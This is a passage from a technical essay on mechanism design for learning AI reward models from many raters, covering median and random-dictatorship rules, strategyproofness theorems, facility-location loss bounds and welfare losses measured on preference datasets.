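Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) give the general reason in *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems*. A person can move the median only by reporting a peak on the other side of it, which moves it away from their true peak. A learner that used the mean, 290 words, would be easy to manipulate, because the same rater could raise it to exactly 400 by asking for 950.

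Unlike random dictatorship, the median on a line also resists coordinated misreporting. To raise the result above 200 words, a group would need a member whose ideal is 200 or less to ask for more than 200, and that member would be worse off.

### Why the truthful rules are medians

Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that the truthful rules for this problem are all medians of a certain kind. Consider a rule that asks each of k raters for their peak $p_i$ and treats all raters alike. It is truthful for every single-peaked preference if and only if there are k + 1 fixed points $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_{k+1}$ such that the outcome is always

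$$\text{median}(p_1, \dots, p_k, \alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_{k+1}).$$

The designer chooses the fixed points before seeing any reports, and may put some of them at the ends of the line. Economists often call these fixed points phantom voters. With five raters there are six phantoms, so the outcome is the sixth smallest of eleven numbers.

| Position of the six phantoms | Resulting rule | Outcome for the five raters |
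|---|---|---|
| Three at each end | The ordinary median | 200 |
| Five at the bottom, one at the top | The shortest length anyone asks for | 100 |
| Two at each end, two at 250 | 250, unless at least four raters want to move the same way | 250 |
| All at 250 | Always 250 | 250 |

Most of the proof is short. Suppose that lengths run from 0 to 1,000 words.

1. If every rater asks for either 0 or 1,000, the outcome depends only on how many ask for 1,000, because the rule treats raters alike. That number runs from 0 to 5, so there are six such outcomes. These are the phantoms.
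2. Now take any reports, with outcome x, and a rater whose peak p is above x. If this rater asks for 1,000 instead, the outcome can't change. If it rose to a point no higher than p, the rater would gain by lying. If it rose above p, a rater with the same peak who particularly dislikes short summaries would gain, and the rule can't tell the two apart because it sees only peaks. If it fell, a rater who truly wanted 1,000 would gain by reporting p.
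3. In the same way, a rater whose peak is below x can ask for 0 without changing the outcome. Once every rater with a peak above or below x has moved to an end, the outcome is still x. So unless some rater's peak is exactly x, x is one of the six phantoms.

The outcome is therefore always a rater's peak or a phantom, and some further counting shows that it is the median of all eleven.

### More than one dimension

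A developer usually has several quantities to set. Kim Border and J. S. Jordan extended Moulin's result to several dimensions in 1983. They showed that if preferences are separable, meaning that a rater's ideal setting on one dimension doesn't depend on the settings of the others, then a truthful rule that respects unanimous wishes must set each dimension by its own one-dimensional rule. Salvador Barberà, Faruk Gul and Ennio Stacchetti proved a similar theorem in 1993 for options on a grid, and named the rules generalized median voter schemes.

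Without separability, a rater can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly when each dimension is put to a separate vote. Suppose three raters vote on whether an explanation should be short or long, and on whether it should include examples. Rater 1 most wants a long explanation with examples, would accept a short one without them, and dislikes the other two combinations. Rater 2 votes for long and no examples, and rater 3 for short and no examples. If rater 1 votes honestly, the result is a long explanation without examples, which rater 1 dislikes. If rater 1 votes for short instead, the result is a short explanation without examples, which they prefer. Border and Jordan found that once raters may hold non-separable preferences, even fairly simple quadratic ones, the only strategyproof rules left are dictatorships.

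Linear rewards are separable because each feature adds its own amount to the total. A developer can still represent rater 1's taste by adding a third feature that equals 1 when length and examples match and 0 when they don't. But no policy can then set all three features independently, because the first two determine the third.

### The box condition

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore assume that a policy can set every feature independently. Write $z_j$ for the average amount of feature j that a policy produces. The box condition requires that every combination of $z_1, \dots, z_d$ within fixed limits, say −1 to 1 for each feature, comes from some available policy. A rater's expected reward is

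$$\theta_1 z_1 + \theta_2 z_2 + \dots + \theta_d z_d,$$

and under the box condition each term can reach its maximum without affecting the rest. The best policy sets $z_j$ to 1 if $\theta_j$ is positive and to −1 if it is negative, so it depends only on the signs. Raters with θ = (2, −0.3, 0.01) and θ = (0.01, −5, 4) want exactly the same policy.

The learner that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose takes the median of the raters' weights on each feature and looks for the best policy under those medians. If the number of raters is odd and no weight is zero, a median is positive if and only if most raters' weights on that feature are positive, so a majority vote in effect decides the sign of each median.

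If the raters report their parameters directly, this learner is exactly strategyproof. When a rater's weight on some feature is positive and the median is too, the rater already gets the outcome they want on that feature. If the median is negative, reporting a larger positive weight leaves it negative, and reporting a negative weight cannot raise it.

The argument requires the median to be some rater's actual weight. With an even number of raters, the usual convention of averaging the two middle values lets raters gain by exaggerating again. If two raters report 0.1 and −0.5, the average is −0.2 and the feature goes to −1. The first rater can report 1 instead, which raises the average to 0.25 and sends the feature to 1. The learner must therefore always use the lower middle value or always use the upper one.

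The median also fails without the box condition. Suppose the only choices are the two actions from the earlier manipulation examples, a with features (1/2, 1/2) and b with features (3/4, 0).

| | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Rater 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Rater 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Median if all are honest | 0 | 0.4 |
| Median if rater 1 reports (1, −1) | 0 | −1 |

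Under the honest medians, a scores 0.2 and b scores 0, so the learner picks a, which is worth 0.70 to rater 1. After the lie, a scores −0.5 and b still scores 0, so the learner picks b, which is worth 0.75 to rater 1. Rater 1 likes the second feature but gains by claiming to dislike it, because the action with more of the second feature has less of the first.

The same conflict exists between all the actions in the impossibility proof. Each action there has its own feature, so $z_j$ is the probability of taking action j. The probabilities add up to 1, so raising one lowers another. A box would have to include a policy that takes every action with certainty, which is impossible.

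Consider three raters who judge three actions with one feature each.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Rater 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Rater 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Median if all are honest | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Median if rater 1 reports 0 for B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

If every rater is honest, the learner picks B, which is worth 0.6 to rater 1. Rater 1 can get A, which is worth 1 to them, by claiming that B is worthless.

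The box condition is hard to meet when every prompt involves every feature. A box in d dimensions has $2^d$ corners, and on a single prompt each corner needs its own response, because no mixture of other responses reaches it. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe language-model responses with 15 features, so a box would require 32,768 suitable responses to a prompt, including one at the upper limit of every feature. If the features include both brevity and amount of detail, such a response is unlikely to exist. The condition is easier to meet when different prompts involve different features. If responses differ only in warmth on half the prompts and only in brevity on the other half, two responses per prompt are enough.

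### Voting on each query separately

Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the box condition by holding votes on decisions instead of features. Their system answers a series of queries, each with two options, such as which of two patients should get a kidney. A rater's reported θ determines which option they vote for on each query. The designer decides in advance how the votes on a query determine the probability of choosing each option. The designer can use majority rule, or choose each option with a probability equal to its share of the votes. The only requirements are that switching a vote to an option never makes that option less likely, and that the system follows a unanimous vote.

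Every such rule is truthful. With only two options, a rater can gain on a query only if their preferred option becomes more likely, and voting against it never makes it more likely. The rater's total reward is a weighted sum over queries, and the result on one query doesn't affect the others, so a lie that changes the rater's votes on many queries can't help on any of them.

In the example with actions a and b, action a has 1/4 less of the first feature than b and 1/2 more of the second. For rater 1, a is worth −0.25 + 0.2 = −0.05 relative to b, so rater 1 votes for b. Rater 2 also prefers b, and rater 3 prefers a. The median of the parameters gave a, but a majority vote on the query gives b by two to one, so rater 1 now gets b by being honest.

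As with random dictatorship, a single set of model parameters can give every rater practically the same expected welfare as the vote results would, so a developer doesn't have to program those results one by one. The model's answers to individual queries may still differ from the vote results.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that standard RLHF, which pools all labels, is a rule of this kind if the training queries have the same distribution as those in deployment, raters label without noise, and the deployed system chooses between two options with the probabilities that the fitted model predicts. This is consistent with the earlier Borda count example, in which rater 3 made Y win by ranking X below Z and W, because the learner there used the fitted rewards to pick one winner from four options. If the system instead chose between pairs of options, the same lie would make it choose Z over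 X more often when offered those two, and rater 3 prefers X to Z. Pooled labels are therefore easier to manipulate when a developer uses them to find the highest-scoring response overall.

Voting by query suits a system that chooses between two given options. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume the developer knows or can approximate the distribution of queries, though they acknowledge this may not hold in practice. A chatbot that composes its own answers has far more than two options per prompt. If raters can rank three or more of them in any order, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again to that prompt.

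### The welfare that majority votes lose

A rule with no dictator can still lose a lot of welfare. Suppose three raters give a feature a weight of +0.1 and two give it a weight of −1, and a policy can set the feature anywhere from −1 to 1. The weights add up to −1.7.

| Rule | Setting of the feature | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | −1 | +1.7 |
| Median (majority vote) | 1 | −1.7 |
| Share of votes, (3 − 2)/5 | 0.2 | −0.34 |

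The median weight is +0.1, so the median rule sets the feature to 1, and no policy could do worse. Moving the feature to −1 would lower the welfare of each of the three raters by 0.2 and raise that of each of the other two by 2. Random dictatorship also achieves the result in the last row on average.

Adding phantoms wouldn't solve the problem. A rule that raises the feature only if four of the five raters want it would choose correctly here. But with three raters at +1 and two at −0.1, it would set the feature to −1, for a total of −2.8 when +2.8 was possible. The learner can't distinguish these two populations by the signs of the reports, and using the magnitudes would give raters a reason to exaggerate.

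If we shift each rater's scale so that their worst setting is worth 0, the median rule gets 0.6 and the best policy gets 4. The welfare ratio is 0.15, which is below the 1/5 that the theorem for unrestricted preferences allows for five raters. The ratio approaches zero as the three raters' weights shrink.

With a single feature, the loss comes entirely from unequal stakes, because a majority vote between two extremes is optimal when everyone has the same amount at stake. With several features, equal stakes don't prevent the loss. For example, three raters might each care about a different feature and slightly dislike the other two.

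| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Reward if all are at −1 | Reward if all are at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rater 2 | −0.1 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rater 3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

For each feature, two of the three raters dislike it, so the median rule sets all three features to −1. Every rater would prefer all three set to +1. No rater can gain by lying alone, but all three would gain if they all claimed to like every feature. The median's resistance to collusion in one dimension therefore doesn't carry over to several dimensions.

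On a scale where each rater's best policy is worth 1 and their worst 0, the median rule gives each rater 1/6 and the opposite policy gives each 5/6, a ratio of 0.2. A fixed dictator would guarantee 1/3 on the same scale. The median rule's ratio approaches zero as the small weights shrink towards zero. So in the worst case, voting on every feature can be worse than following a single rater, even when all raters have the same amount at stake.

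### Whether the median approaches the mean

Kleine Buening and colleagues' learner, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), estimates each rater's parameter from labels and scores policies under the least favourable medians that still fit the data. They state that if the box condition holds and raters are honest, the learner's suboptimality is very likely at most a constant times √(d/k), up to logarithmic factors, plus an estimation error that vanishes as each rater supplies more labels. They also bound a rater's gain from lying at roughly κ√(d/n), where n is the number of labels per rater and κ is smaller when that rater's comparisons cover the possible policies better.

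If the first guarantee were correct in general, the median learner would be nearly optimal for a large pool of raters with plenty of labels. The √(d/k) term comes from a lemma that the median of the raters' parameters approaches their mean as k grows. In the March 2025 version, the lemma requires only that the parameters are drawn independently from a distribution without heavy tails, which includes any distribution with bounded weights.

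The lemma is false for skewed populations. Suppose 60 per cent of a large population value a feature at +0.1 and 40 per cent at −1. The mean weight is −0.34, but the median is +0.1. With five raters drawn at random, a majority vote sets the feature in the wrong direction about 68 per cent of the time. This rises to about 98 per cent with 101 raters and practically 100 per cent with 1,001. The suboptimality then stays at 0.68 per rater, however many raters join.

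The proof wrongly assumes that the chance of a rater's weight exceeding the mean by some amount t is well below a half. This would make it unlikely that at least half the raters have such weights, as they must for the median to exceed the mean by t. In the skewed population, that chance is 0.6 for every t up to 0.44. The median is always within one standard deviation (0.54 here) of the mean, but the gap between them need not shrink as more raters join.

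Assuming symmetry would repair the lemma, because the median and mean of a symmetric distribution are equal. In their NeurIPS abstract, Kleine Buening and colleagues repeat the claim that the learner converges to the optimal policy as raters and samples increase, and the only condition they name is policy coverage. The skewed population is a counterexample to the claim as stated, since better coverage doesn't change the sign of the median.

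Under the box condition, the policy depends only on the signs of the weights, so the median and mean weights need only have the same sign on each feature. Full symmetry is not required. Where the signs differ on a feature that can range from −1 to 1, the loss per rater is twice the absolute value of the mean weight.

The skewed case also undermines Kleine Buening and colleagues' claim that exaggeration can't increase suboptimality because it only keeps the signs of the estimated weights correct. With noisy labels, a rater whose weight is only slightly positive has a reason to overstate it, so that the estimate doesn't come out negative by accident. But when a majority with weak preferences outvotes a minority with much more at stake, an accidental change of sign would improve welfare, and exaggeration makes that change less likely.

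This version of the example with three raters at +0.1 and two at −1 leaves out the pessimistic step. Each rater labels 25 pairs of responses, and in each pair the feature is 1 in the first response and −1 in the second. An honest rater with a weight of +0.1 prefers the first response about 55 per cent of the time, so their estimated weight has about a 0.69 probability of being positive. The estimates for the other two raters are almost certainly negative, so the learner raises the feature only if the estimates for all three +0.1 raters are positive. This happens about a third of the time, and the expected total is about +0.57. If the three raters exaggerate strongly enough to make their labels consistent, the total is −1.7.

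A developer can look for such features by comparing the mean and the median of the estimated weights, but the comparison is informative only if the raters didn't exaggerate. The developer also can't use it to choose the learner's rule. If the learner switched to the mean whenever the mean and median had different signs, a rater on the losing side of a vote could change the result by exaggerating, and the learner would no longer be strategyproof.

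## Comparing the loss with facility-location bounds

Economists and computer scientists have also measured how much welfare is lost by requiring truthfulness in the facility-location problem. A town wants to build one or more identical facilities, such as libraries. Each of n people reports where they live, and a rule picks the sites. The rule is judged by the total distance from people's true homes to their nearest library. Its loss factor is the worst-case ratio of that total to the smallest possible total.

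Ariel Procaccia and Moshe Tennenholtz used this problem in 2009 to launch a research programme called approximate mechanism design without money. Computer scientists usually approximate when a problem is too hard to solve exactly, but here, as Chan and colleagues explain, they approximate because the mechanism must be strategyproof. Given everyone's true location, a computer could easily find the best sites on a street, so any loss there comes from requiring truthfulness. Payments would remove the loss. Feldman, Fiat and Golomb (2015), in *On Voting and Facility Location*, note that a well-known payment scheme is truthful and minimises total distance, but that ethical or legal rules often exclude money, as they do in elections.

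### One facility on a line

If everyone lives along one street and the town builds one library, putting it at the median home minimizes the total distance people travel. We can show this by pairing the leftmost person with the rightmost, the second from the left with the second from the right, and so on inwards. Wherever the library is, the two members of a pair together travel at least the distance between their homes, and exactly that distance if the library is between them. The median is between the members of every pair, so it minimizes the distance each pair travels. If someone in the middle has no partner, the median is that person's home, and they travel nothing.

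The five raters wanted summaries of 100, 150, 200, 400 and 600 words. Any single length is at least 500 words in total from the shortest and longest requests, and at least 250 from the 150-word and 400-word requests, so the total distance can't be less than 750. The median of 200 words reaches this minimum, while the mean of 290 words has a total distance of 840. Raters also can't gain by misreporting their preferences when the median is chosen, so requiring strategyproofness causes no welfare loss in this example.

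The proof gives each person's distance equal weight. If some people lost much more per unit of distance than others, the median could do as badly as it did when three raters with weights of +0.1 outvoted two with weights of −1. The facility-location problem avoids this by assuming that everyone loses the same amount per unit, so a person's location determines how much they lose at any facility site.

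Equal rates also make the feature-by-feature median optimal for reward learners under the box condition. If raters agree on how much each feature matters and disagree only about which way it should move, each feature is like a street with raters living at its two ends.

The median is no longer optimal if the town wants to minimize the longest journey instead of the total. The best site is then halfway between the two outermost homes, and the leftmost person can pull it closer by claiming to live further left. Chan and colleagues report that the median can make the longest journey twice as long as necessary, and that no deterministic truthful rule guarantees better. A lottery lowers the factor to 3/2 by choosing the halfway point with probability 1/2 and each outermost home with probability 1/4. So a developer who wants to protect the worst-off rater may have to accept a worse result for that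 rater to keep reports truthful, even where truthfulness doesn't reduce average reward.

Extra dimensions increase the loss only to a limited extent when outcomes are measured by straight-line distance. Ma and Peng (2026) report in *Breaking the 4-Approximation Barrier in Strategyproof Two-Facility Location* that taking the median of each coordinate has a loss factor of √2 in the plane, the best possible for a deterministic truthful rule, and at most 1.547 in any number of dimensions.

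### Two facilities on a line

A second library makes the cost-minimising rule manipulable. Suppose one person lives at 0, 98 people live at 1/2 and one lives at 1. The best plan builds one library at 1/2 and the other at 0 or 1, for a total travel distance of 1/2. If the rule breaks this tie in favour of 0, the person at 1 has to travel 1/2. But if that person claims to live at 1.1, building at 0 and 1/2 appears to give a total distance of 0.6, while building at 1/2 and 1.1 gives 0.5. The rule then chooses the second plan, and the liar travels only 0.1. Everyone still has the same cost per unit of distance, but people can now exaggerate how isolated they are, which works much like exaggerating the strength of a preference.

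Procaccia and Tennenholtz proposed the two-extremes rule, which builds one library at the leftmost reported home and another at the rightmost. No one gains by lying about where they live, because the two outermost people already have a library at home, and anyone else can move a library only by claiming to live beyond one of the ends, which moves that library further away from them.

In the example, this rule builds at 0 and 1. The 98 people in the middle each travel 1/2, for a total of 49 instead of 1/2. The loss factor is 98, or n − 2 in general.

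Total travel under the two-extremes rule is at most n − 2 times the total under the best plan. The best plan divides the street into a left group and a right group, each with its own library. The two outermost members of a group together travel at least the group's width, so total travel under the best plan is at least the sum of the two widths. Under the two-extremes rule, one member of each group travels nothing and the others travel at most the group's width. Neither group has more than n − 1 members, so at most n − 2 people in each group travel, and total travel is at most n − 2 times the sum of the widths.

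Procaccia and Tennenholtz proved that every deterministic truthful rule has a loss factor of at least 3/2, and conjectured that the factor must grow in proportion to n. Lu and colleagues raised the lower bound to 2 and then, with the three-address population described earlier, to (n − 1)/2. Fotakis and Tzamos closed the remaining gap by proving that, for five or more people on a line, a deterministic truthful rule with a bounded loss factor either always builds a library at one fixed dictator's home or is the two-extremes rule.

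A dictator doesn't lower the loss. Suppose the dictator lives at 0, 98 people live at 0.001 and one person lives at 1. The best plan puts libraries at 0.001 and 1, and only the dictator travels, for a total of 0.001. A rule that has to build at 0 does best by putting its other library at 1, so the 98 people travel 0.001 each and the loss factor is again 98. So n − 2 is the best factor that a deterministic truthful rule can guarantee.

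### How the proof narrows the choice to two rules

Fotakis and Tzamos's proof uses menus like those for reward learners, but each person's menu lists the places where they could get a library.

1. Take three people, two of them close neighbours and the third far away. The best plan costs very little, so a rule with a bounded loss must give the distant person one library and the neighbours the other.
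2. Placing the neighbours' library is now a one-facility problem, so the rule must use one of Moulin's medians. Its fixed point may depend on who the distant person is and where they live.
3. Fotakis and Tzamos show that this fixed point has to be at one extreme or the other. One extreme gives the library to the neighbour who lives further from the distant person, as the two-extremes rule does. The other leads to a dictator, or to someone who is a dictator for nearly every order of the three people along the street.
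4. To cover larger populations, they treat everyone at the same address as a block, using the lemma that identical people can't gain by lying together. They start with three addresses and add more by induction.

The loss gets worse with three or more libraries. Fotakis and Tzamos prove that no deterministic truthful rule that treats everyone alike has a bounded loss factor, even for three libraries and four people on a line. With two libraries and three people on roads that meet at a single point, no deterministic truthful rule has a bounded loss factor, even one that favours particular people.

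### What a lottery changes

Lu and colleagues designed a truthful lottery for placing two libraries, called the Proportional rule. It builds the first library at the home of a person picked at random, and the second at the home of another person, picked with probability proportional to their distance from the first. In the example with 98 people at 1/2, the first pick is almost always someone in the middle and the second is then someone at one of the ends, which gives the best plan. If the first pick is at an end, the second is still in the middle 98% of the time. The expected total distance is about 0.52, so the loss factor is 1.04, compared with 98 for the two-extremes rule. In the worst case the factor is 4, for any number of people and any layout of the town.

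In August 2026, Ma and Peng made the first improvement on the factor of 4, lowering it to 11/3. Their lottery uses the Proportional rule with probability 2/3 and otherwise picks a pair of people with probability proportional to the distance between them. Each rule alone has a factor of 4, but the Proportional rule does worst when almost everyone lives at one of the best sites, while the pair rule does worst when the unavoidable travel is spread over many people. The combined rule is truthful on a line and in ordinary space of any dimension, but not for every definition of distance. Any fixed mixture of the two rules has a factor of at least about 3.52.

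Ma and Peng also prove that no truthful lottery can guarantee a factor below 1.207. In their example, equal numbers of people live at 0 and 1, and about 59% as many as at either end live at 1/2. The best plan is to build at 0 and 1. If someone in the middle claims to live extremely far away, the best plan changes to building at that distant place and at 1/2, where the liar actually lives. A truthful rule can't let the lie shorten the liar's trip, and everyone else in the middle travels the same distance as the liar, so the rule must do worse than the best plan in at least one of the two cases.

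A lottery also helps with three or more libraries. Chan and colleagues cite a truthful lottery whose loss factor is at most n for any number of libraries on a line.

### Why a lottery doesn't rescue the reward learner

With deterministic rules, the loss factor grows in proportion to the number of people in both problems, but for different reasons. It is k for a reward learner with normalised rewards, and n − 2 for two libraries. When raters can hold any ranking, a truthful learner must have a dictator, whose favourite may be worthless to everyone else. People on a street have more limited preferences, and the two-extremes rule has no dictator. Its loss comes from placing the libraries at the two outermost people's locations, however many people live between them.

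A lottery solves the second problem because a randomly chosen person probably belongs to the crowd, and a library at one member's home also serves the other members. In the four-rater summary example, a randomly chosen rater's favourite is worthless to the other three, even though every rater likes style S almost as much as their own favourite.

The rewards in the table can't come from distances. If we treat 1 minus each reward as a distance, rater 1 is at distance 0 from style A and 0.01 from S, so A and S are at most 0.01 apart. Rater 2 is 0.01 from S and therefore at most 0.02 from A. But the table puts rater 2 at distance 1 from A, which violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. If rewards don't have to come from distances, no truthful lottery that uses only rankings can guarantee noticeably more than 1/k of the best welfare once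 there are enough actions.

The factors k and n − 2 also measure different things, so comparing their sizes is misleading. If each person's reward is 1 minus their distance, the two-extremes rule achieves a total reward of 51 in the example with 100 people, and the best plan achieves 99.5. A loss factor of 98 in costs therefore corresponds to a welfare ratio of 0.51. In the four-rater example, picking one rater's favourite has a total cost of 3, compared with 0.04 for S. This is a loss factor of 75, and it grows without limit as the value of S approaches 1. A ratio of costs becomes very large whenever the best plan's total cost is close to zero. Suboptimality avoids this problem and is about 0.49 per person for the libraries and 0.74 for the summaries.

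### Random dictatorship when rewards are distances

Suppose each rater has an ideal policy, and their reward is minus the distance between that ideal and the policy the learner picks. The learner must choose from a fixed list of candidate policies, which may not include anyone's ideal. Anshelevich and Postl (2015) prove in *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences* that random dictatorship then has a loss factor of at most 3 − 2/k for any distances that obey the triangle inequality. To sketch the argument, let X be the best candidate, $c_i$ rater i's distance from X, and C the sum of these distances.

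1. If the lot falls on rater i, the learner picks the candidate Y closest to rater i. Y is no further from rater i than X is, so X and Y are at most $2c_i$ apart.
2. Rater i's cost is at most $c_i$, and every other rater j's cost is at most $c_j + 2c_i$.
3. The total cost is therefore at most $C + 2(k-1)c_i$. Averaging over all k raters gives

$$C + \frac{2(k-1)}{k}\,C = \left(3 - \frac{2}{k}\right)C.$$

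If every rater's ideal is on the list, Y and X are only $c_i$ apart and rater i's cost is zero, so the factor falls to 2 − 2/k.

The bound of 3 − 2/k is tight. Suppose nine raters have X as their ideal, candidate Y is 2 units from X, and a tenth rater is halfway between X and Y but very slightly prefers Y.

| Rule | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Best policy, X | 1 |
| Tenth rater as fixed dictator, Y | 19 |
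| Random dictatorship | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 19 = 2.8 |

The factor of 19 for the fixed dictator is an example of a general result. Kanellopoulos and Voudouris prove in *Truthful Two-Facility Location with Candidate Locations in Metric Spaces* (October 2026) that 2n − 1 is the best factor a deterministic truthful rule can guarantee when it chooses from fixed candidates and the distances can be any metric. Their model has two facilities, but the lower bound holds even when people care about only one. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which applies because a person who is far from all the candidates, and almost equally far from each, can rank them in any order.

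This case resembles the reward learner more closely than the case of two libraries on a street does. Distances allow every ranking, the deterministic rule has a dictator, and its loss grows with the number of people. But a lottery brings the factor below 3. If people all like the same compromise, distances limit how strongly they can disagree about one person's favourite.

The bound also depends on distances putting all raters on a common scale. Suppose nine raters are about one unit from both X and Y and slightly prefer Y, while the tenth has X as their ideal, is two units from Y, and cares a hundred times as much about each unit of distance. The total weighted distance is about 9 for X and 209 for Y. Random dictatorship picks Y nine times out of ten, for an expected total of 189 and a loss factor of 21. This factor grows without limit as the tenth rater's weight on distance rises. Random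 dictatorship's guarantee of 1/k doesn't prevent this, because it requires non-negative rewards, and a reward of minus the distance is never positive.

### Choosing from a short list

Even on a line, the median can lose welfare if the learner has to choose from fixed candidates. Suppose the candidates are at 0 and 2, and 49 raters have their ideal at 0 and 51 at 1.01. The median rater prefers the candidate at 2, which is a total distance of about 148 from the raters' ideals, compared with about 52 for the candidate at 0. Feldman and colleagues prove that the best guaranteed factor is 3 for deterministic truthful rules and 2 for truthful lotteries. Their lottery orders the votes from left to right and picks one at random, with a higher chance for votes near the middle.

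They also show that a rule that learns only each person's favourite candidate can't beat these factors on a line, even if it doesn't have to be truthful. A developer who knows only people's favourites can therefore require truthfulness without worsening the guarantee.

Something similar holds for more general distances. *On the Randomized Metric Distortion Conjecture* (2021) gives an example in which every lottery that uses only rankings, truthful or not, has a loss factor of at least 2.063. At least part of random dictatorship's factor of 3 therefore comes from not knowing the distances. It is less clear how much truthfulness adds. *Random Dictators with a Random Referee* (Fain, Goel and colleagues, 2020) states that every truthful rule has a factor of at least 3, but Feldman and colleagues prove this only for truthful rules that use just each rater's favourite. For truthful rules that use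 full rankings, they prove a lower bound of 7/3.

Random dictatorship does well on average but can carry a serious risk. In the ten-rater example, it has a 10% chance of picking Y, whose total is 19 times that of the best policy. Fain and colleagues propose asking two randomly chosen raters for their favourites and letting a third choose between them. This would lower the chance of picking Y to 2.8% and the expected total to about 1.5. But the rule isn't strategyproof in general, because a rater may do better by naming a compromise that the third rater is more likely to accept.

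The size of the loss also depends on which facts people can misreport. In the October model, people's addresses are private, but everyone knows which of two different facilities, such as a school and a library, each person wants to be near. Each person's cost is the sum of their distances to the facilities they want. With fixed candidates on a line, the best deterministic factor is 7. Kanellopoulos and Voudouris (2026), in *Discrete Truthful Heterogeneous Two-Facility Location*, study the opposite case, in which addresses are public and people may lie about which facilities they want. The factor falls to 4/3 on a line and is at most 2 on any connected network. Part of the improvement comes from assuming that no two people share an address. The lowest possible total cost for n people is then at least n − 2, so the ratio can't become huge because of a near-zero denominator.

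## Choosing what to give up: welfare, exact truthfulness or free feedback

Without payments, no learner can guarantee both exact truthfulness and near-optimal welfare for every population of raters who care about the policy. Random dictatorship keeps reports truthful without payments but gives up welfare. Payments can restore the welfare if raters are willing and able to pay. A developer can also tolerate small gains from lying, or avoid the bound by recruiting raters who have no stake in the policy.

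### Running a random dictatorship as one model

Taken literally, random dictatorship requires a separate model for each rater and a draw among them. The single model that Wojtowicz and colleagues use instead has the same expected impact, their name for a vector that determines every rater's welfare when a system chooses between two options:

$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\cdot\theta}} - \frac{1}{2}\right)\right].$$

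Here α is the difference between the features of the two options in a query, and the fraction is the probability that a system with parameter θ picks the first option. The expectation is over the queries the system will face. A rater's welfare, relative to a coin toss between the options, is the inner product of their parameter with ψ. Two systems with the same impact are therefore equally good for every rater.

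The developer finds the right parameter as follows.

1. For each rater, compute the impact of a system that always picks the option this rater prefers.
2. Average these impacts over the raters, which gives the expected impact of random dictatorship.
3. Solve for the parameter that has this impact.

Suppose length is the only feature, and two raters like longer responses while one likes shorter ones. The two responses differ in length by 1 unit in half the queries and by 3 units in the other half. Random dictatorship picks the longer response with probability 2/3 in every query. A single model with a weight of about 0.28 on length picks it 57% of the time when the difference is 1 and 70% of the time when it is 3. Both methods have an impact of 1/3, so no rater has a reason to prefer either method.

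If all three raters liked longer responses, random dictatorship would always pick the longer one. A single model can only approach always doing so as its weight grows without limit. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that an exact solution exists unless the average impact lies on the edge of the set of possible impacts, as it does here.

### What random dictatorship loses on real preferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues measured the losses of random dictatorship using linear parameters fitted to people's choices in four datasets.

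- In the kidney data, respondents made about 400 choices each between two patients, who differed in features such as years of life gained and years spent waiting.
- In the food data, 19 stakeholders of a charity called 412 Food Rescue made 45 choices each between possible recipients of a donation.
- The language-model data came from the 2,387 Community Alignment annotators who had supplied at least 20 comparisons.
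- The trolley problems came from Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose between two groups of characters. Wojtowicz and colleagues kept people with 100 to 500 responses and screened out bots.

| | Features | Unseen choices predicted | Average majority margin | Welfare lost | Loss factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 5 | 87.8% | 0.66 | 15.7% | 1.19 |
| Language-model responses | 15 | 74.5% | 0.60 | 26.0% | 1.35 |
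| Food distribution | 7 | 79.5% | 0.52 | 31.0% | 1.45 |
| Trolley problems | 20 | 60.1% | 0.41 | 41.8% | 1.72 |

The prediction figures for kidneys come from 77 people, and those for trolley problems from a random sample of 200.

The majority margin explains much of the loss. It is the gap between the shares of people on each side of a query, so a margin of 0.66 means a split of 83% to 17%. If every query split people this way and everyone had the same amount at stake, the best system would always choose the majority's answer, while random dictatorship would choose it 83% of the time. Random dictatorship would then achieve 66% of the best system's welfare gain over a coin toss, a loss of 34%. The actual loss for kidneys is less than half of that, presumably because margins vary and the queries with large majorities contribute most of the welfare.

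These losses use a coin toss as zero, whereas random dictatorship's guarantee of 1/k of the best welfare requires non-negative rewards. To compare the two, we can set each rater's zero at their worst possible system. This adds the same amount to every system's welfare, and that amount is at least the best welfare measured from a coin toss, so the share lost is at most half the figure in the table. On this scale, random dictatorship achieves at least 84% of the best welfare for the 19 people in the food data, where the guarantee is about 5%, and at least 87% for the 2,387 annotators, where the guarantee is 0.04%.

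### Who gains and who loses

On the language-model data, some annotators do worse than they would under a coin toss, whether the system maximises average welfare, uses standard RLHF or imitates a random dictatorship. When choices are nearly deterministic, welfare varies least between people under random dictatorship in all four datasets, with RLHF a distant second. This makes sense because a system that maximises average welfare sides with the same people every time a query recurs, while random dictatorship sometimes sides with the minority. Random dictatorship therefore tends to help people whom the majority often outvotes and hurt people close to the average preference.

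Wojtowicz and colleagues also tried maximising average welfare subject to a minimum for each person. This removes the worst outcomes, but average welfare falls as the minimum rises. Most of this loss comes from raising a few people to the minimum, and leaving one of them out would help everyone else. The rule computes these minimums from reported preferences, so raters have an obvious reason to exaggerate how badly they would do.

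### What the four datasets leave open

The four datasets contain only choices between two options, so no query can include a compromise like summary style S. The results therefore provide little evidence about a learner that picks one response out of thousands.

The fitted parameters also measure how much a choice matters to a rater by how consistently they choose. A rater who would suffer badly from a wrong answer but labels erratically counts as having little at stake. Random dictatorship does worst when one rater has enormous stakes, and this method could easily miss that rater.

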